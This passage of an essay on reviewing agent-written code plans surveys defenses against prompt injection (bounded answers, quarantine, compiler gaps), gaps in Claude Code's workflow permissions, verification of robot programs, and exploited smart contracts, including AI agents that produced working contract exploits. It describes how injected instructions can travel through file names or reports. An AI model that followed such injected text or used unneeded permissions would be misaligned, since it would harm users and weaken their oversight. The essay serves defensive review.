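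A short list of permitted answers restricts the attacker further. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports without opening them. A separate program gives the report to a fresh model with no access to the network or the agent's files, asks whether the report describes a certain kind of fault, and accepts only one of three fixed words. Each call gives the report's author at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the agent, as long as delays and failures carry no further information. That is too little to pass on an account number or a new instruction. In the shop, however, someone with a false complaint could gain 200 euros from a single bit.

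*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) instead lets the planner read untrusted documents but only propose actions. A gate checks the proposed actions, and then a second component, which sees summaries or extracted fields rather than the documents, carries them out. The planner can therefore react to what the documents contain, but an attacker who writes a document can also influence what the planner proposes, so the gate's rules matter much more.

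### What a user approves in Claude Code

Anthropic put runtime model calls into everyday use in May 2026, when it released dynamic workflows for Claude Code. Claude writes a JavaScript program that starts many *subagents*, each a model with its own task and tools. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how a developer used workflows to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Eleven days after the first commit, the translation had about 750,000 lines and passed 99.8 percent of the existing tests.

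If the shop kept its complaints in files, a workflow might begin like this:

```javascript
const found = await agent("List the complaint files in inbox/.",
                          { schema: fileList })
const answers = await pipeline(found.files, file =>
  agent(`Is the complaint in ${file} justified?`, { schema: yesOrNo }))
```

Each `schema` specifies the form of an answer, and the call fails if the agent's output still doesn't fit after five attempts. `yesOrNo` restricts the second kind of answer to a label, but `fileList` accepts any list of strings. An instruction in a file's name could therefore end up in the next agent's prompt.

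According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the command-line version shows the planned phases before a run and lets the user start the run, cancel it or read the script. The desktop app shows the workflow's name, its phases and a usage warning. The phase titles are only the agent's summary of its script.

How often Claude Code asks depends on the permission mode:

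- In manual mode and in the mode that accepts file edits automatically, it asks before every run, unless the user has waived this for a saved or built-in workflow.
- In auto mode, where a classifier reviews the agents' actions, it asks only before the first workflow. If the user has switched on the `ultracode` setting, which lets Claude decide when to write a workflow, it doesn't ask at all.
- In the mode that bypasses permissions, and when another program runs Claude Code, it never shows this question, although permission rules can still block the launch in the second case.

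Anthropic recommends auto mode for workflows. A user who follows this advice approves one script, and later scripts start without approval.

The script itself can't read files, run shell commands or load libraries. Reading the clock or asking for a random number causes an error, so that a relaunched run makes the same agent calls. A run can start at most 1,000 agents, and by default no more than 16 can run at a time.

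The subagents are far less restricted, since they can change files and run commands. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes a read-only type for searching code and a general type with every tool available to subagents. Users can also define types with fewer tools. Subagents follow the permission rules of the user's session, and Anthropic says they inherit the session's mode if that mode is auto, accepts edits or bypasses permissions.

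Anthropic's documentation has been wrong about the permissions of workflow agents. PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows use Incorrect Permissions* reported in June 2026 that these agents inherited the session's mode, although the documentation said they would always run in the more limited mode for accepting edits. The current page no longer includes this statement. Someone who had read every line of a script would still have misjudged what it could do, because the agents' permissions weren't in the script.

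Anthropic has closed some other gaps. Claude Code now marks a prompt from a script as computed text rather than as the user's request, so the classifier in auto mode no longer has to rely on the script to determine what the user wants. The keyword that starts a workflow now works only in a prompt that the user types. In earlier versions, it also worked in someone else's comment on a code change.

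### Programs that write their own next part

A workflow script at least exists in full before it runs. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system for very long prompts in which the model writes code in stages during the run. The system stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the prompt's length, its beginning and instructions for accessing the rest. The model writes code to search or split the text, and this code can call a model on each piece. The model then receives a shortened version of the output and writes more code, until it has an answer.

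Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, using the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls on individual pieces. The scores are out of 100:

| Method | Questions about code | Research in 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code, but no calls to a model | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Code that calls a model | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
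| The same, up to three levels deep | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

For the first two tasks, most of the gain came from keeping the text in a variable. A coding agent that kept the documents in a file scored 94.0 on the research task. Calls to a model mattered more for OOLONG, where nearly every line of the text needs a label, and OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on nearly every pair of lines. Deeper recursion didn't help every model. With Qwen3-Coder, the OOLONG score fell from 48.0 with one level of recursion to 32.0 with three, partly because the model's syntax errors spread to the lower levels.

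The code in these tests only had to produce an answer, so the worst outcome was a wrong answer and a large bill. Comparing every pair of 1,000 complaints, for example, takes 499,500 model calls. If the session also contained `refund`, any later piece of code could call it. Zhang and colleagues leave runaway costs and guardrails to future work.

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) removes the fixed loop that normally gives a model its next turn. In O'Connor's language, SPELL, the model's output is a program that runs immediately. To continue after a tool call, the program adds the result to its own text, passes the text to a model and runs whatever the model adds. It can also delete parts of its text before passing it to the model.

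Running the longer program would normally repeat all the earlier tool calls. SPELL prevents this by allowing effects only in the program's last expression, so an old tool call does nothing once the model has written something after it. O'Connor introduced the rule to make programs safe to rerun, but it would also help a reviewer, because on each turn a checker has to find the effects of only one expression and any functions it uses. The person who sets up the system can also withhold whole groups of functions, such as those that write files. Since a program can delete its own history, a team using SPELL should save every version.

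With GPT-5.4 at medium effort, SPELL solved 171 of 300 software tasks from SWE-bench Lite, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI solved 172 with three times as many tokens. On AppWorld, a test with simulated apps, SPELL completed 42 percent of tasks, compared with 63 percent for Codex. The programs were mostly ordinary loops, and the models rarely delegated work to other agents, although they could when asked. In games that required several agents to work at the same time, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 9 of 24 trials and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 22.

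### Checking new code at the place where it will run

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, accept that code will appear during the run and have the compiler check it at that moment. A program written in Scala contains a gap, `agent[T](task)`, where `T` is the type of result the program needs. When execution reaches the gap, a model writes code to fill it. The compiler checks this code as if a programmer had written it there, and sends any errors back to the model for another attempt. For example:

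```scala
val paid: Int = agent("Refund this charge and return the amount.")
// The model writes:
//   refunds.refund(charge.id, charge.amount)
//   "done"          // text, but the program needs a number
```

The compiler rejects both lines together, so no refund goes out. In ordinary Python, the program would issue the refund before reaching the mistake.

The new code can use only the names available at the gap, so these names act as its permissions. Restricting the type of the result is not enough protection. If the program needs a yes-or-no answer about a complaint while `refunds` is available, the model's code could make a refund and then return "yes". The shop should put the question in a separate function that receives only the text of the complaint.

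Code that fills a gap may contain further gaps, and the compiler checks each one in turn. The types don't prevent this from going on forever, so LACUNA lets the user set a maximum depth.

In a test on difficult research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6 percent of the code snippets, and a question needed 0.7 retries on average. LACUNA did less well on customer-service conversations, where DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76 percent of 392 tasks with it and 90 percent with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call these results "on par", but a 14-point gap would matter to most businesses. The weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 29 percent with LACUNA and 33 percent with ordinary tool calls, and the compiler rejected 89 percent of its snippets on telephone-service tasks.

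On AgentDojo, 7 of 949 attacks succeeded against LACUNA with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 1 succeeded with o4-mini-high. Zhao and colleagues point out that the compiler can't stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse a permission the task needs.

### Permissions and budgets that shrink

An agent that starts other agents should be able to pass on only permissions it holds, and should pass on as few as possible. Capabilities enforce the first rule, since no program can hand over a reference it doesn't have. This also covers recursive agents, such as those in ELBA. Claude Code's inherited permission modes don't narrow automatically, so an agent that only reads complaints can end up with the same permissions as the session that started it.

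Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) recommends a pattern called quarantine, in which agents that read untrusted public text can't take highly privileged actions, and other agents act on the information. Each script has to set this up, so a reviewer should check which tools the reading agents have. The acting agents need some protection too, because a long free-text report from a reading agent could pass on an attacker's instructions.

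Budgets also need to cover the whole run, because limits on each agent multiply. If every agent may start ten others, three levels can contain 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 agents without any agent breaking its limit. A limit for the whole run, such as Claude Code's 1,000 agents, prevents this. The spending cap inside `refund` limits total spending in the same way, as long as all agents share it.

A reviewer should also check which limits the system enforces. Claude Code's size guideline, by default fewer than ten agents on most plans, is only advice to Claude. The warning about large workflows, which normally appears above 25 agents or a projected 1.5 million tokens, doesn't stop the run.

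### Reviewing again when new code appears

An approval covers only the text that existed when someone gave it. If a model writes new code later, the system should pause and put that code through the same checks as the original plan. LACUNA does this for types and permissions, and a shop could add checks for its own limits on amounts.

People can't read every new piece of code. In LACUNA's research test, DeepSeek V4 Flash went through about six rounds of code per question. At 5.8 minutes per piece, the shorter of the average times in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, a person would need about 57 hours to read the code for 100 questions. Involving a person only when new code needs a permission that the approved plan didn't include, or would do something nobody can undo, is more practical.

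When LACUNA rejects a snippet, everything stays as it was before that snippet, but refunds from earlier snippets have already gone out. A plan should therefore finish the steps that may produce new code before it takes its first irreversible action. Claude Code's workflows can't stop to ask the user for a decision, so Anthropic advises running each stage as a separate workflow when someone needs to sign off between stages.

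### How much to leave open

Some tasks need decisions during the run. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that a plan written before the agent reads any untrusted data can't adapt to that data unless the system allows replanning or limited feedback. Anthropic argues that separate agents also help with long tasks, where a single agent may stop after 35 of 50 items, favour its own findings or lose track of a restriction, but gives no measurements. PromptArmor's *What is the risk of Claude Dynamic Workflows?* objects that one prompt can start hundreds of agents that edit files and run tools with little approval of individual actions.

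The best evidence for leaving parts of a plan open until it runs comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose tests used model calls only to read and process text. A shop can get that benefit without letting a model decide what happens to its money. The evidence for letting a model choose actions or write code with side effects is weaker. SPELL and LACUNA did about as well as ordinary agents on some tests and worse on others. But those ordinary agents also chose their steps as they went, so the comparisons can't show how much worse a complete plan written in advance would do.

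For complaints, the shop can limit the model to answering yes or no, save the answers before anyone approves the refunds, and take the amounts from the payment service. If the model also writes the emails, they can wait in an outbox until someone has read them. In other work, such as finding out why a server keeps crashing, the agent can't know its fifth command until it has seen the result of the fourth. The person who approves that plan is approving permissions and a budget, so the approval screen should show those instead of a list of phases.

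## Checking robot programs written by language models

Robotics researchers have used language models to write robot programs since 2022. These programs depend on model calls at almost every step while they run, because the robot relies on neural networks to interpret its camera images. A robot's mistakes can also be harder to correct than a wrong refund, because physical damage such as a broken glass can't be undone.

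### From an instruction to a program

In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave a language model perception functions, which report what the cameras show, such as an object's position, and motion functions, which move the robot. The prompt also contained example instructions, each followed by code that carries it out. The model then wrote programs for new instructions. In earlier systems, a model chose from a fixed list of skills, so moving a can "a bit to the right" required a skill for exactly that. Here the model could write code that reads the gripper's position and adds 10 centimetres.

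For a household robot, such a program might look like this:

```python
# Throw away the plastic cup in the living room.
go_to("living room")
cup = find_object("plastic cup")
if cup is not None:
    pick(cup)
    go_to("kitchen")
    drop_into("recycling bin")
```

Liang and colleagues tested the programs in simulation with coloured blocks and bowls, using instructions and objects that did not appear in the examples. The programs completed 80 percent of the multi-step tasks and 62 percent of the tasks that required precise spatial reasoning.

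By 2026, this method had become part of larger systems. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes some that turn generated programs into behaviour trees (branching structures of conditions and actions) and others in which an agent keeps writing and running code in response to the results. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), an agent writes a set of tools as code, then decides during the task which complete motion to run next. The researchers freeze the tools before testing, so a reviewer could check them in advance, but not the order in which the agent will use them.

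Results still depend heavily on the model and its set-up. On the 25 simulated tasks of *CodeActionBench* (2026), the success rates of nine agent configurations ranged from 2.7 to 73.3 percent.

### Checking the text

Before running a program, Liang and colleagues check that it contains no import statements, names that begin with two underscores, or calls to `exec` or `eval`. These checks block some forms of reflection, though a list of permitted constructs would be safer. The checks also don't restrict movement, so a program that drives the arm into the table would pass.

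A checker can also compare the arguments with the robot's stored information. *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2023) had five models write programs for robots that run errands in buildings. For four of the models, 34 to 81 percent of the impossible actions were attempts to visit places or pick up objects that the model had made up. Checking the program against a list of rooms would catch an invented room before the robot moves. Invented objects are harder to catch because people move objects around.

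### Assertions about the scene

Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022), in *ProgPrompt*, had a model write assertions that the robot tests as it works, together with steps to take if they fail. This is part of a plan for heating salmon, in a notation that resembles Python:

```
assert('microwave' is 'opened')
    else: open('microwave')
putin('salmon', 'microwave')
```

Assertions can catch forgotten steps. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small model had to write a program to stack a red cube on a green one. The program moved the gripper above the green cube and opened the gripper, but never picked up the red cube. An assertion that the robot was holding the red cube would have failed.

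Singh and colleagues tested GPT-3 on ten household tasks in a simulator, running each task five times. It completed 34 percent when the example programs in its prompt contained assertions and 28 percent when they didn't, but this difference was no larger than the variation between runs. The simulator supplied the exact state of every object, but the researchers couldn't track state reliably on a real arm, so they left assertions out there. In one real run, the robot had to put bottles in a box, and the system mistook a soup can for a bottle.

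If the robot doesn't know whether a condition holds, it can find out first. In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) check a program with an SMT solver, then estimate how likely each step is to work in the current scene. If the estimate is too low, a model writes a short program to gather the missing information, for example by testing whether a drawer is locked. That program goes through the same checks before it runs.

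They compared this system with two others on a real arm that lacked some of the information it needed:

| System | Tasks completed | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Programs without extra checks | 10.6% | 53 |
| Programs that a language model checked | 10.6% | 29 |
| Solver check, with probing of the scene | 57.5% | 7 |

Checking the code alone prevented nearly half of the irreversible actions but didn't help the robot complete more tasks. A solver check without probing also added little in simulation. When more than half of the essential observations were missing, this check raised the average success rate across four kinds of task from 17.5 to 22.5 percent, while the full system reached 61 percent. These tests used GPT-4o-mini, which is now old. With the stronger model o3, the full system still outperformed unchecked programs on the longest simulated tasks, completing 75 percent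 compared with 45 percent.

### Rules in temporal logic

*Temporal logic* expresses rules about what must happen always, eventually or next. A household might have the rule "never enter the kitchen while carrying glass". With G for "always", a first attempt could be:

```
G NOT (in_kitchen AND holding_glass)
```

This is stricter than the English rule, because it also stops the robot from picking up a glass that is already in the kitchen. With X for "at the next step", a formula can forbid only the entry:

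```
G NOT (NOT in_kitchen AND holding_glass AND X in_kitchen)
```

A checker can turn such a formula into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks which rules are still satisfied after each action. The cup program passes because the robot enters the kitchen holding a plastic cup.

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) uses automata to supervise a robot agent based on GPT-4. A language model translates rules from English into temporal logic, and an expert checks the formulas. If the agent proposes an action that breaks a rule, the system blocks it, returns an explanation and prompts the agent for another action. The system also prevents the agent from stopping too early, for example when it has opened a fridge but not closed it.

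In simulated household tasks with one to five everyday rules, the agent obeyed all the rules in 56 percent of runs when they were only in its prompt. This rose to 94 percent with the automaton, and to 100 percent once experts had verified the formulas. The agent still completed 98 percent of the tasks. In two tasks on a real four-legged robot, with up to ten rules each, the supervised agent again broke no rules, while programs in the style of *Code as Policies* obeyed them all in 55 percent of runs.

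The perfect scores depend on knowing whether statements such as `holding_glass` are true. Yang and colleagues took this information from the simulator. For the real robot, they gave the agents access to the objects' states and assumed no mechanical failures.

*VerifyLLM* (2025) instead has a language model judge each action in the context of up to five actions before and after it, using terms from a temporal-logic formula. The model can move, remove or add steps. This may expose a redundant or misplaced step, but it doesn't prove that the plan obeys the formula.

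### Simulation before motion

A simulator can show what a whole program would do before the robot moves. Hu and colleagues built RoboEval, a benchmark with 16 tasks, each worded five ways. Each model wrote 50 programs per wording, for a total of 4,000 programs per model. The simulator tracks rooms, objects and people, but not physics. It runs each program from several starting situations, and a checker compares the resulting actions with temporal rules.

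Checking only the final answer would miss some faults. In one task, the robot asks people in their offices to choose a snack and reports how many chose something savoury. The robot could skip an office and still report the right number, so the rules require it to visit every one. GPT-4 never produced a correct program for 1 of the 80 task wordings, and StarCoder, a weaker model, never produced one for 39. Many programs failed at "come back and tell me" because they hadn't saved the robot's starting location.

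Hu and colleagues also used the simulator to screen programs. Each program had to get through five runs in randomly varied worlds, and if it failed, the model wrote a new one. All five models improved. But the simulator detected only crashes and impossible actions, so a program that left out the instruction to come back could still pass. The five runs could also miss a rare situation.

Factories can simulate the robot's controller too. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a system that checks the structure of an industrial robot program, runs it on a virtual controller, and sends any errors to a language model to correct.

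Success rates in even a detailed simulator can differ widely from real ones. Fu and colleagues trained a small model to write programs for simulated tasks. Its programs stacked one cube on another in 44 of 100 simulated trials but in 19 of 25 trials on a real arm. The simulated rate was too low here, but it could be too high for a different object or surface.

### Limits that the controller enforces

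A robot's controller can limit force or speed regardless of what the program requests. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) used an arm that stops when the estimated external force or torque exceeds a threshold. They tested an agent called AMP1 in 108 real-world trials across 12 tasks, and it succeeded in 104. Most of its difficulties came from collisions with the table, the walls of a bin or the arm itself, which could trigger the stop. The agent could then send a request to clear the error, make a new plan and continue.

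Letting the agent clear the error makes it more useful but weakens the stop as a safeguard, because an agent that misjudges what the arm has hit can push again. A person should decide whether the arm may continue when it is working near people.

The program shouldn't control the force limit either. On one of the robots Fu and colleagues used, the maximum force is an optional argument of the movement function, so a program can leave it out. A controller with its own limit would still protect the surroundings. But a force limit doesn't prevent all damage, since the robot could break an object by dropping it on a hard floor, and opening the gripper takes very little force.

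### A correct program that breaks a glass

Suppose the living room contains a drinking glass and no plastic cup, but the perception function labels the glass "plastic cup". The program still passes every check:

- The text uses only permitted functions and known rooms.
- An assertion that the robot is holding a plastic cup passes, because it relies on the same perception function.
- The temporal rule passes, because the system records `holding_glass` as false.
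- The simulation succeeds, because the simulated object really is a plastic cup.
- The controller measures no unusual force.

The program is otherwise correct, but the label is wrong, so the robot carries the glass into the kitchen and drops it into the bin, where it breaks.

Fu and colleagues saw similar errors in simulation. When programs queried the perception model for the can of alphabet soup, it often selected a can of tomato sauce. With the objects in unfamiliar positions, the robot put the soup in the basket in only 1 of 50 trials, though poor grasps contributed to the failures. In another case, the function that chooses where to grip a cube returned a point about 65 centimetres from the cube, near the robot's base. The language model then added a test that rejects points close to the base. A reviewer could require the program to check the grip point against the cube's position from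 the start.

Similarly, the household robot could weigh the cup as it lifts it, since a drinking glass is much heavier than a plastic cup. The rule could treat every cup as glass until a second sensor shows otherwise, which would cause false alarms but would stop an unrecognised glass from counting as safe. Neither measure stops the robot from reaching for a cup that someone has taken away, so it also has to look again just before gripping.

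*Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code, considers the link between code and the physical world the main bottleneck in controlling robots with code. Code uses definite symbols to control a robot that must deal with uncertain positions and contact.

### Robots without a program to review

Some robots don't use a written program. A *vision-language-action model*, trained on recordings of robots doing tasks, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands directly. *World-action models* are also trained specifically for robot control. Reviewers can test either kind of model and limit what the robot may do, but they can't read a plan beforehand.

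Vision-language-action models and world-action models are fast but still unreliable. Bagherieh and colleagues report that on RoboLab-120, a benchmark of 120 simulated tasks, the best vision-language-action model on the public leaderboard completed 49.2 percent and the best world-action model 42.9 percent. In the 108 real trials, a leading vision-language-action model succeeded 30 times and a leading world-action model 49 times. When told to put away every tool except the hammer, both sometimes picked up the hammer. A program would include that exception as a condition that a reader could see.

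AMP1 uses a general model such as Claude Opus 5.5, which looks at the scene, writes code or commands the arm, and looks again. With Gemini 4 Argon, it completed 85.6 percent of the RoboLab-120 tasks. On seven other simulated tasks, it succeeded in all 700 trials, while programs written by human experts succeeded in 82.6 percent.

Part of AMP1's lead in the real trials may come from error recovery, because a controller error ended the trial for the two specialised models. AMP1 is also slow. Its successful real trials took 280 seconds on average, and the robot spent three quarters of that time waiting for the model to reason. The specialised models averaged 62 and 44 seconds, though their successes were mostly on easier tasks.

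The best results in robotics now come from agents that decide as they go, so a reviewer can't approve the whole plan in advance. A household could still restrict which rooms the robot enters, check each proposed action against its rules, and set limits in the controller.

Fu and colleagues suggest having a coding agent order the steps and recover from errors while a vision-language-action model performs delicate movements such as pouring. If the agent wrote its part as a complete program, a reviewer could read which objects the robot is meant to handle and when, but not how the movement model would carry out each call.

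## What exploited smart contracts show about public, audited code

Robot programs are hard to approve in advance partly because they depend on neural networks that nobody can read. By contrast, anyone can inspect the code of a *smart contract*, which is a program on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep together. A smart contract can hold money and pays it out exactly as its code specifies, with no employee to stop an odd payment. Many owners pay specialist firms to audit the code before launch, so if careful reading were enough to make code safe, these contracts should be safe.

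### The DAO and the Parity wallets

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a contract on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. Its source code was public, and a security firm had reviewed it. In spring 2016, investors put in about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. About seven weeks after the launch, an attacker took about $50 million of ether.

The DAO's contract paid an investor before lowering the investor's balance. On Ethereum, a payment can run code that belongs to the recipient, and this code could withdraw the same money again before the balance changed. Programmers call this fault *reentrancy*. To spot it, a reader had to notice the order of the two steps and know that a payment could run the recipient's code. Programmers had publicly warned about such faults days before the theft, but The DAO's developers had replied that no money was at risk.

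The company Parity made a wallet that let several owners share control of their ether, and two faults hit it in 2017. Developers had audited an earlier version, but Parity then split the wallet into small contracts and a shared library, which left a set-up function open to anyone. About six months after the new version's release, an attacker used that function to take over three wallets and steal about 30 million dollars.

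Parity quickly published a corrected library, but nobody assigned an owner to the library itself. In November, a user became its owner and deleted it, which froze about $150 million in 587 wallets. An outside contributor had suggested assigning an owner in August, but Parity thought this was only a convenience and put it off.

### Balancer

Balancer is an exchange where people trade cryptocurrencies against shared pools of money. On 3 November 2025, attackers stole $121.1 million from its second version. AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* reports that emergency measures protected or recovered $45.7 million of this. The faulty code had been public for more than four years.

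When a trader asked for a specific amount, the code rounded that amount down instead of up, so the pool charged slightly too little. The error was normally negligible, but the attackers created conditions that made it large. According to a comment in the code, the rounding could cause an error only if someone replaced a certain scaling function. In July 2021, the developers added a type of pool that replaced it, and a later version of the comment left this caveat out.

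Four firms had audited parts of Balancer's second version. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, write that their firm's second audit ended on 10 September 2021, ten days before the developers added the type of pool that suffered most of the attacks.

Another firm, Trail of Bits, came closer to catching the rounding problem. According to its *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), its auditors reported the problem in a related type of pool in October 2021. They couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it there, so they marked it "undetermined severity". In September 2022 they reviewed the pools that attackers later robbed, but the scope of that review explicitly excluded the mathematical library.

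### Kelp DAO

The largest theft in the first half of 2026 didn't require a fault in a contract. Kelp DAO issues a token called rsETH, which customers can move between blockchains. A contract on Ethereum held some of these tokens and released them when it received a valid message from another blockchain. On 18 April, an attacker used a forged message to take tokens worth $292 million.

OpenZeppelin found nothing wrong with the contracts, which did what their code specified. The weakness was in how the bridge between the blockchains was set up. According to Runtime Verification, a company that does formal verification, only one outside verifier had to confirm each message, so an attacker who controlled that verifier could pass off a forged message as genuine. A reviewer could have read every line of the contract correctly and still approved it. The refund script has a similar weakness, because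 it would pay out on forged records if `list_charges` returned them.

### How many robbed projects had been audited

These cases are famous because they were expensive, so they may not be typical. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) examined 218 thefts between January 2022 and March 2026, totaling 7.76 billion dollars in losses. In 105 of them, or 48 percent, the victim had at least one public audit. Those 105 thefts accounted for about 55 percent of the losses.

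However, about half of all losses came from stolen keys, phishing, tampered software components and hijacked votes, which did not require a fault in the code. In the largest case, attackers stole 1.44 billion dollars by tricking employees of the exchange Bybit into approving a disguised change to a wallet. Auditors had checked the contract, but not the screen on which the employees approved the change.

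Even an audited project may contain code that no auditor has read. In *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026) compared attacks with the exact scope of earlier audits. They collected 135 incidents from the first half of 2026 and found public audits for 68 of the projects. In 46 of those cases, the attack went through something that no audit covered, such as a signing key, a website or a later contract. In 20 cases it went through audited code, and two cases were unclear. The 46 cases made up 94 percent of the losses across the 68 projects, or 72 percent without the two largest thefts.

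Beyer and two of the three researchers behind the second study work for audit firms, which look better when a theft falls outside an audit's scope. But the second study includes clear failures of review. For two projects, Makina and Ekubo, the researchers matched the exploited code to the exact version that auditors had examined less than six months earlier.

### What tools and proofs catch

Automated tools would have stopped few of the major attacks. Beyer cites a study by Chaliasos and colleagues, who tested five tools against 127 of these attacks and found that the tools could have prevented about 8 percent, all involving reentrancy. In another study Beyer cites, Perez and Livshits found that attackers had exploited fewer than 2 percent of 23,327 contracts flagged by six tools. The rest were not necessarily false alarms, since a contract can have a real fault but hold too little money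 to be worth robbing.

Formal verification missed the Balancer fault because nobody had specified the right property to prove. According to Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), the company proved in 2022 that customers' shares in a Balancer pool never added up to more than the total number of shares, and that nobody could create new shares without adding assets. Neither property limited what a trader could gain from a series of trades. Certora had also replaced some mathematical functions with simpler versions to make the proofs manageable, and it acknowledges that such simplifications can hide small rounding errors.

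Certora has since named two properties that would have exposed the fault. One is that a trader who swaps one currency for another and back never ends up with more than before. The other is that no operation lowers the value of a share. Certora proved the first property for Balancer's third version, which did not have the fault, but only on a simplified pool because the full system was too complex for its prover.

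Nobody knows how many thefts audits and proofs have prevented, because a fault that developers fix before launch never appears in the loss figures. The public reports Beyer collected from 22 audit firms contain 4,098 findings of critical or high severity. Some of those faults would probably have led to thefts.

### AI agents as attackers and reviewers

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published a test of whether AI agents could steal from smart contracts in simulation. They used 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together produced working attacks on 207. The models' training data might have included accounts of some of these thefts, so the researchers separately examined contracts exploited after that data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13 of 20 such contracts.

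They then ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known faults. Each model found two new faults, with a combined value of 3,694 dollars. One pass with GPT-5 cost 3,476 dollars, or 1.22 dollars per contract, so an attacker would barely have made a profit. Four days after the agent found one of the faults, a real attacker independently used it to take about 1,000 dollars.

Later results depend on the model and the set-up. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on 22 thefts that took place after the models' release. The best agent detected 65 percent of the faults, but none of 110 attempts produced a profitable attack. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had exploited all 12 contracts in a new version of Xiao and colleagues' test, with eight attempts at each. It was the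 only model to succeed on Makina, whose auditors had missed the fault. Older models also exploited some of the 12, so the stronger model probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies. In Peng and colleagues' set-up, the agents had to collect data from the blockchain and prepare the tokens for the attack themselves.

All 12 contracts were known to have a fault, so the perfect score doesn't show how reliably the model would recognise a sound contract. Tests of AI reviewers have the same problem. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 117 faults from earlier audits. If an agent reports a fault outside that set, the benchmark provides no way to check whether it is real. OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four of the faults listed as severe in the benchmark can't be exploited in practice.

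Attackers also have an easier task than reviewers, since they need only one fault and can tell whether an attack worked by checking whether they got the money. On EVMbench, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71 percent at exploiting faults, but agents sometimes stopped an audit after finding one. When Peng and colleagues repeated the benchmark's detection test, the best agent found 47.5 percent of the faults.

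A reviewer can use this by having an agent attack the plan. For the refund script, the agent would try to invent charge records that get a customer more money than the shop owes. The reviewer could check in the sandbox's log whether the attack works, without having to trust the agent's judgement. Even if the agent finds no working attack, the script may still be faulty.

Agents could also help with findings like the one Trail of Bits couldn't resolve. Peng and colleagues note that hints from people raised one agent's exploit score on EVMbench from 65 to 96 percent. An auditor who suspects a fault but can't tell whether it matters could give the agent that suspicion as a hint.

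### Applying the lessons to a code plan

The faults in The DAO, Parity and Balancer came from combinations of parts that could each look reasonable alone. Certora's test of swapping back and forth suggests a similar test for refunds. If the shop runs the script twice on the same charges, the second run should refund nothing. The refund script keeps no record of earlier runs, so it fails this test unless `refund` rejects charges it has already refunded. The test is easy to run, and it could expose the mistake even if the reviewer doesn't understand how the parts interact.

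Balancer's proofs covered totals but not what one trader could gain. The refund script's limit of 100,000 euros has the same gap, since it doesn't restrict who gets the money. To find missing rules, a reviewer can ask what a dishonest customer would want, which is to keep the goods and get back more than any overpayment. The shop needs a rule against that. This won't find every missing rule, but it starts from what an attacker would gain rather than from what is easy to prove.

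Outside data needs its own checks. Lending contracts often accept one currency as security for a loan in another and rely on an outside source for the price. Rekt, a news site that covers cryptocurrency thefts, reports that in September 2026 an attacker drove up the price of a token on the lending service Tectonic about 300-fold and borrowed 120.4 million dollars against it. The blockchain's operators reversed 10,961 blocks of transactions to recover most of the money. Beyer counts 43 thefts through manipulated prices, with losses of 666 million dollars.

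The refund script uses no prices, but a shop that sells in several currencies would need exchange rates to apply its 200-euro limit. A wrong rate could make a 2,000-euro refund look like a 20-euro one. The script could reject any rate that differs from the previous day's by more than a few percent. That check wouldn't have helped Kelp DAO, where the forged message looked valid and the remedy would have been a second, independent verifier. The shop could likewise compare the charges with its own order records before paying.

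Changes after the audit are easier to handle in a code plan than in a contract, because the interpreter can refuse to run any text that differs from what the reviewer approved. But Parity's library and Balancer's new pools show that a change elsewhere can make previously harmless code dangerous. To guard against this, approvals can lapse when a tool such as `refund` changes.

In the DAO, Parity and Balancer cases, someone had noticed the problem before the loss. Rekt describes a similar case in 2026, when a flaw in software that several blockchains share led to a series of thefts. The developers had known about the flaw since April but apparently misjudged its severity. A reviewer can reject a code plan on suspicion alone, because the agent can rewrite a 20-line script in minutes.

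### Where the comparison fails

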